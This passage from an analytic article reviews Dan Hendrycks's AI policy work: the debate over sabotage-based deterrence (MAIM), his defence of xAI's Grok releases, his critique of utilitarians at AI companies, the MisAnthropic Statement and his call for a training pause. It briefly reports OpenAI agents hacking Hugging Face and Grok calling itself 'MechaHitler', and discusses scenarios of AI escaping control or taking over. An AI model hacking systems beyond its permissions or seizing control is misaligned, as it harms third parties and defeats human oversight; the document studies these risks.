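| B also attacks targets unrelated to AI | 100 | −60 | 40 | 37.5% |
| A loses its investment but values dominance far more | 1,000 | 20 | 40 | 98% |
| An agreement rewards restraint | 100 | 20 | 60 | 50% |

The RAND objection is decisive only if a sabotaged state loses nothing beyond the project, which seems unlikely. But the fourth case is a serious problem for MAIM, because "Superintelligence Strategy" itself says that total dominance is at stake. Sabotage has to be more certain or more painful to deter a state from pursuing a larger prize.

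David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, made a similar point in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Deterrence by denial convinces a state that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens to leave it worse off even if the project succeeds. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers can return to a saved copy of a model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of those within its reach. In tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them but never stopped them. If sabotage can only delay projects, MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which makes a wider war more likely.

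Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Threats aimed at a recursion would push that state towards safer methods. Protecting the project would divert money from research, and refusing to negotiate would reveal the state's intentions to everyone else. They say that, in practice, no state would race at all costs if it expected such a response.

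The first part of this answer is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim than the one the critics attacked. Slowing a rival and making its methods safer would be valuable, but it would not prevent superintelligence. The second part depends on the threat being strong enough, which the critics dispute.

### Retaliation and decisive advantage

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence in April 2025. Their essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, lists seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, including a clear line that nobody may cross, a visible attack and an identifiable attacker. They found that AI deterrence clearly lacked four of them and might lack the other three. For instance, an AI attack might be impossible to trace, so the victim would not know whom to punish.

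Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer on attribution. MAIM doesn't depend on punishing an attacker, so a government may hesitate to start a recursion if it expects sabotage from someone, even if it could never prove who did it. MAIM may even work better when attacks are hard to trace, since covert sabotage is then safer for the state that carries it out.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not deal as well with the risk of retaliation against the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might decide that sabotaging an American datacenter was too dangerous, even if it feared American dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American position as proof that a vague threat can deter. But if vague nuclear threats protect the American power grid, they might also protect American datacenters,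 which MAIM requires to stay vulnerable.

Wildeford and Delaney also question whether one country would ever get far enough ahead to dominate the others. They put China only about six months behind the United States and note that it could probably steal American models. Nuclear states might also protect their weapons well enough to keep them out of an AI system's reach.

The reply is that today's small gap is weak evidence of what would happen during a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja note that leading AI companies plan to automate their research, and argue that a government can't base its security on the hope that the companies will fail. That is a sound reason for a government to prepare, but a weaker reason to expect one to risk war, because a plan to automate research does not show how quickly the automated research would advance.

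### Speed and redlines

In this debate, a redline is a threshold of AI development that a state says would provoke it to intervene. In spring 2025, Hendrycks gave the example on X of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He wrote that such a recursion would probably take months and be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage".

Abecassis thought this redline came far too late. Others think a recursion could plausibly move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. A state could also approach the line gradually, automating a little more of its research each month, so that its rivals never have a clear moment to act. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, so a rival can't easily tell harmless progress from dangerous progress.

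Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that inspections could support earlier redlines if it turned out to be faster. They add that a redline need not be exact, since courts enforce laws that require people to act "reasonably", and that states can clarify their limits through talks or through mild interventions that show they are serious.

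This is a good answer to the claim that MAIM needs precise redlines. It is a weaker answer to the problem of speed, because a state can't spend months clarifying its position if its rival needs only weeks. It also doesn't resolve a circularity that Abecassis found in the paper. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they may need the inspections to know when to make the threat. As a way out, Abecassis considers threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, which would be a much more aggressive policy.

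MIRI would prefer to put the redline much earlier, when advanced chips are manufactured or concentrated in large datacenters. Governments could monitor this more easily, but they would be preventing the development of advanced AI altogether and delaying some of its benefits. MAIM would then look much more like an enforced moratorium.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

In August 2025 Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states would often misread each other's progress in AI. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and CAIS funds. Arnold thinks *Superintelligence Strategy* relies too much on chips, computing power and datacenters as signs of progress. Better algorithms, model designs or uses of data could matter just as much and would be harder to see from outside. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials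 in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost much less to develop than its American counterparts.

Such mistakes could be dangerous in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage the project. Or it might miss a breakthrough and act too late. More spying would not necessarily help, because a state that monitors its rival by stealing its plans could also use them to catch up. Fear of missing a breakthrough might lead either side to attack first.

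Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say the problem comes from the race itself. Without MAIM, they argue, states would still fear each other's projects and would have no agreed escalation ladder or inspections to slow them down. This is a fair defence of the inspections, but it does not fully answer Arnold, because a government that has prepared to sabotage its rivals can act on a false alarm more quickly than one that hasn't.

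In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that for deterrence to work, each government must take superintelligence seriously and know that at least one other major power does too. It must also expect that power to intervene, and expect the intervention either to succeed or to end in total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it. A government might make the same bet against a rival that was prepared to act, and keep developing superintelligence until the rival intervened.

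Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as security officials learn more about AI. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They are probably right that intelligence agencies will watch foreign AI projects and prepare to disrupt them, since that is already their job. But an agency's preparations are weak evidence that a president would use force, and even weaker evidence that a foreign government would believe the threat.

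### The debate since the reply

In December 2025 Delaney reviewed the exchange and estimated how likely MAIM was. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the view that governments should encourage it. For the prediction, Delaney assumed that the United States was ahead and gave a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, Delaney gave a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that a forecast can be unlikely even when each step it depends on is likely.

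*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), published the same month, gives another reason to doubt the nuclear comparison. It models a nuclear power considering a first strike that has a probability π of destroying its enemy's arsenal. If the strike fails, retaliation does damage D. Acting also has a fixed cost I. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / π. With a 50% chance of success and no fixed cost, this threshold equals D, so doubling D doubles the prize needed to justify an attack.

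In the model's AI race, D does not affect a state's decision. Waiting does not reduce the risk that a rival causes a catastrophe, so even a much worse catastrophe gives the state no extra reason to wait. MAIM challenges that assumption, because a state that can sabotage its rival may be able to hold back without leaving the rival free to continue. The result therefore depends on whether sabotage works, which Abecassis doubts.

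Technology could also make MAIM less stable over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could prevent a race and slow both sides down. But if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, states could threaten each other only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to gain some years while governments build a more verifiable system, so their argument doesn't depend on today's vulnerabilities lasting.

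Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to avoid disaster and keep its long-term options open without trying to win the race or slow it. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons.

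In the invented example, this would lower the value of winning. If that value fell from 100 to 60, a state that stood to lose its investment would be indifferent at a 50% chance of being stopped, rather than 75%. However, resilience against a foreign army is less obviously useful against a superintelligence that nobody controls, and that danger is half of the argument for MAIM.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to explore how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. To see one way this might happen in the invented example, suppose a project nobody stops has a 30% chance of ending in a loss of control, which state A values at −100. Racing is then worth 40, the same as restraint, even without any threat of sabotage. A government that takes the danger seriously might prefer to stop if it could trust its rivals to stop too.

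That trust would have to come largely from verification, which is still at an early stage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use AI to dominate them. It would be difficult to show that a known AI system has neither the ability nor the inclination to help do so, especially if its developers wanted to keep their methods secret. Even a system that refused such requests would offer limited reassurance, because anyone with access to its weights can easily remove the training that makes it refuse.

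Inspectors could check where chips are and how much computing a datacenter uses without judging a model's intentions, but governments would still have to let them in. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that major powers may refuse, particularly at secret state facilities. It also cites the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, as a precedent.

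## The break with AI companies and the call for a pause, 2026

While Hendrycks was urging governments to inspect and restrain AI projects, he was advising companies that ran them. He became xAI's safety adviser in 2023, when Elon Musk founded it, and began advising Scale AI in November 2024. He also advised Meta. xAI and Scale AI each paid him a symbolic dollar, and he held no shares in xAI. These terms removed the usual financial conflict, but his reputation was still tied to the companies, and he publicly defended xAI at least twice.

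### Defending Grok

In March 2024 xAI released the weights of Grok-1, the model behind its chatbot, for anyone to download. Hendrycks supported the release on X. He wrote that wider access would help society prepare for stronger systems. He also wrote that Grok-1 posed no severe risk of helping people make bioweapons or cyberweapons, but he gave no test results that others could check. His support was consistent with his campaign for SB 1047, which would have blocked only releases that posed an unreasonable risk.

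The same problem caused a bigger dispute in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model. An earlier version of Grok had just praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible", according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Other critics claimed the company had not done any testing for dangerous capabilities.

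Hendrycks denied this on X. He wrote that xAI had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Barak and Marks both worked for competitors, but Marks's questions were fair, and Hendrycks's post did not answer them. xAI had also promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments.

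xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 August, about six weeks after the release. It covers abuse by users, worrying tendencies in the model itself, and knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. The card supports Hendrycks's statement that xAI tested the model, but it is weak evidence of how much testing came before the release. It also shows why the delay mattered. As AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out, xAI rated Grok 4's abilities in biology and chemistry as strong, so preventing misuse depended on its safeguards. For the first six weeks, outsiders had no report on those safeguards.

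### The argument against utilitarians at AI companies

By autumn 2026 Hendrycks was attacking AI companies more openly, especially Anthropic, the one best known for its interest in safety. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned because AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to the risk surged, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81*, an issue of CAIS's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

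On the day Coxon resigned, AI Frontiers, the magazine Hendrycks edits, published his essay *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), about the moral beliefs of people who build AI. The essay criticizes total utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. Total wellbeing here means all pleasure minus all suffering, in every being that can feel, with no extra weight for humans.

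If AI systems can feel, utilitarianism must count their pleasure too. Hendrycks argues that they might get more pleasure than humans from the same amount of energy, and that there could be far more of them. Total pleasure would then be greatest if AI systems received nearly all the world's resources. Philosophers have long used an imaginary creature of this kind, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism. Hendrycks cites a paper in which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider a compromise that would give such AI systems 99.99% of resources and leave humans with 0.01%.

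Hendrycks worries about what utilitarians at AI companies would do if they had to choose between human safety and a vast amount of AI wellbeing. He does not accuse them of wanting humans to die out. In his example, the public votes to keep humans in charge of society. Some utilitarians might see this as a permanent loss for the universe and release AI systems able to take control, accepting some risk of human extinction.

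An example with invented numbers shows how large that risk could be. Suppose a future in which humans keep control contains 1 unit of wellbeing, a future full of flourishing AI contains 1,000, and a future in which a hostile AI kills everyone contains none. Someone who cares only about the expected total would hand over control if the chance of the flourishing AI future were higher than 0.1%.

The argument is valid, but Hendrycks has much less evidence that people with power over AI would act on it. He relies partly on estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they think AI will be morally better, and about one in twenty because they think AI will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks calls the second group accelerationists and considers them less dangerous because their views sound more callous and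 win fewer converts.

These are one researcher's estimates for AI professionals in general. Hendrycks uses them to suggest that utilitarian thinking is common among AI leaders, but they cannot establish that. Someone could also believe AI is morally superior without being a utilitarian.

His other evidence is personal ties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two central effective altruist organisations and now works at Anthropic. Such ties make it likely that Anthropic's leaders know these ideas well, but they are poor evidence of what the leaders believe. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. Matthew Adelstein and Tom Davidson, the two writers he cites as open to giving AI control, have both worked at Forethought, a think tank. Davidson was comparing rule by AI with rule by a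 single human.

Readers sympathetic to effective altruism raised a more basic objection. An AI that escaped human control would probably pursue an arbitrary goal and produce no wellbeing for anyone, so a utilitarian has as much reason as anyone else to make sure AI is safe first. In the invented example, if a few decades of research would raise the chance of a flourishing AI future from 50% to 90%, waiting would be worth 900 units instead of 500, less a small loss for the delay. Under utilitarianism, an early gamble is better only if waiting is impossible or would not improve the odds.

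This reply removes much of the danger, but it doesn't cover Hendrycks's own example, in which utilitarians believe that a vote will permanently keep AI out of power. In that case, his critics have to rely on uncertainty, since a utilitarian may doubt that AI can feel anything, or fear that it would mostly suffer, and so prefer that humans stay in control. The effective altruism movement has also spent years trying to prevent human extinction, which suggests that its members are not indifferent to it.

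### Eigenism and its costs

Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, in which people weight the wellbeing of others by how closely connected they are to them. A simple version would multiply each being's wellbeing by a weight between 0 and 1 and add up the results. This is utilitarianism if every weight is 1, and egoism if everyone but oneself has a weight of 0. With intermediate weights, a parent may put a child far ahead of a stranger and still care about the stranger.

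Eigenism can protect humans from being outweighed by AI only if people give AI wellbeing a small enough weight. At a weight of 1 in 2,000, the flourishing AI future would be worth 0.5 units to them, less than the 1 unit from keeping control. But if that future held 10,000 units instead of 1,000, it would be worth 5, and the simple version would favour AI again.

Smaller weights solve this problem, but distant humans may then count for very little too. According to one critic, a table in the paper that sets out Eigenism gives a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from a different culture combined, which few people would call common sense. Critics also ask whether the theory would excuse favouring one's own race or sex, if people feel closer to those who resemble them. Hendrycks says it does not support racism.

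Critics also complained that he treats an unwelcome conclusion as proof that impartiality is wrong. Slave owners would have found its conclusions unwelcome too.

Hendrycks's practical proposal is more troubling than the philosophy. He calls utilitarian influence in the AI industry an "insider threat" and suggests that the American government block it once AI can do more of the research. Officials would then have to judge employees by their moral beliefs, and could easily abuse that power. They would also be intervening as AI research became automated, a stage Hendrycks treats as especially dangerous in his work on deterrence.

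### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Amodei, who led Anthropic, had signed CAIS's statement on extinction in 2023.

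About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and the leaders of several groups that want to halt AI development. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc. Two months earlier, Hendrycks had quoted Verdon in "Suicidal Compassion" as an example of someone willing to let AI succeed humanity. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement, were not listed on the website at launch.

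Hendrycks said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all saw the danger of a company that treats its own dominance as the greater good. The range of signatories makes the statement hard to dismiss as the work of one faction. But the list shows little about what should happen next, since some signatories want AI built as fast as possible and others want it stopped.

Hendrycks wrote on X that safety groups agreed with him in private but feared losing funding. This is plausible, because effective altruists finance much of the field and have close ties to Anthropic's leaders (CAIS itself received a lot of money from Open Philanthropy). But he didn't name the groups, so readers can't check how many there were or what they agreed with.

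CAIS made three charges, which Constantin (2026) set out in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. One is that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and a signatory, developed this charge the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). AI executives often say that they cannot stop the race, so it is better for a careful company to take part. Soares was not sure whether this argument could ever be right, but said that anyone who makes it has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to race.

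CAIS also accuses Anthropic of weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable, in February. CAIS says the company dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. This is the most serious of the charges, since such a promise matters most when rivals are not stopping. The claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is less convincing, because Congresswoman Valerie Foushee publicly criticised the reported changes that same month and linked them to pressure on the company from the Department of War (Office of Congresswoman Valerie Foushee, 2026).

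CAIS also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The best recent evidence was a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and arguably made stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it already was.

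Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said congressional offices had asked to see the company's proposals as legislation, and the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz thought this defense missed the central problem, because a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it will settle for. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The episode supports the charge that Anthropic asked for weak rules, but it doesn't prove that the motive was profit.

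Other safety researchers doubted that the problem was specific to Anthropic. Joe Benton had left the company's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Benton thought Anthropic had avoided anything as severe partly through luck. His view of competition is very close to Hendrycks's theory that it rewards careless developers whatever their intentions. If that theory is right, moving investment from Anthropic to a rival would not make anyone safer.

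The statement replies that only Anthropic sells itself as the safe choice. Safety branding may well attract staff and money that would otherwise go elsewhere, but it does not imply that the company's warnings are fake. A month before the statement, Alexander (2026) pointed out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the heads of AI companies had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Their sincerity does little to answer Soares, however, because someone who sincerely expects a catastrophe has even more reason to try to stop the race.

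### What the pause would stop

On the day the statement appeared, Hendrycks announced that he no longer advised AI companies. Hours later, at the New York Times DealBook Summit, he called for an indefinite pause on the largest AI training runs.

Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026) outlines the pause. Developers would stop training bigger general models, but could still train narrow ones, such as voice models or AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. They could also keep selling access to their existing models. Meanwhile, they would make those models more reliable, fix the weaknesses that let users bypass their safeguards, and help secure critical infrastructure.

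Hendrycks said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years, so a "more blunt intervention" was now necessary. The obvious example is SB 1047, which most of the big developers fought even though it would have let them keep training larger models. He also thought the November midterm elections had shown how strongly voters feel about AI, and that this made it possible to discuss a pause openly in Washington.

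This explains his change of tactics better than it explains why a pause would work. Companies that defeated a requirement to test their models will presumably fight much harder against a ban on training new ones. But a pause is easier for voters to understand, and the state would not have to judge whether a company's tests are any good.

On the panel, Hendrycks also accused Anthropic of having no safety plan. According to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had acknowledged in September that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making sure it does what people intend. That is a narrower admission than having no safety plan at all, but it is still a strong reason for Anthropic, or any rival without such a plan, not to build superintelligence yet.

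A pause would delay or prevent any benefits that better models could bring, including in medicine. Hendrycks said that leading developers other than Google have few people working on healthcare, in some cases one or none, because they earn their money from coding. That only partly answers the concern, since hospitals and drug companies can use general models not designed for them.

The proposal also leaves a gap, because companies would keep their existing models and could use them to look for better training methods. The ban would stop them from trying those methods at full scale but not in smaller experiments, and a later model might need much less computing to reach the same ability.

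### Enforcement and surveillance

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, objected on the same panel that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Whether he is right depends largely on how much computing power a banned training run would need.

A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 1047, would keep about 32,000 advanced chips busy for three months, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Only a large datacenter can do that, and it needs a great deal of electricity and equipment from a few suppliers. A government could require companies to report such datacenters and could send inspectors to them. It would learn a lot about a few firms without learning anything about what ordinary people do on their own computers.

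Hendrycks had already argued for such inspections in his work on deterrence, as a way for rival states to check each other's AI projects. They matter even more for a pause, because his 2025 strategy paper rejected a moratorium partly on the grounds that states could not trust each other to keep it. Inspecting American companies would not solve that problem unless China and other countries accepted inspections too.

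Hodak's objection becomes stronger the longer the pause lasts. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. After four years, a model that once needed 32,000 chips for three months would need about 400. Many more organisations could afford that many chips, and inspectors would find them much harder to track. The government would have to keep lowering its threshold and watch more people, or accept that the pause was failing. Controls on the sale of chips would slow this but not stop it.

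A pause would also need to be run by someone the public trusts. Two months before the summit, Olson (2026) argued in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it. Hendrycks is less exposed to that suspicion because he left his advisory posts, although he held them until hours before he called for the pause.
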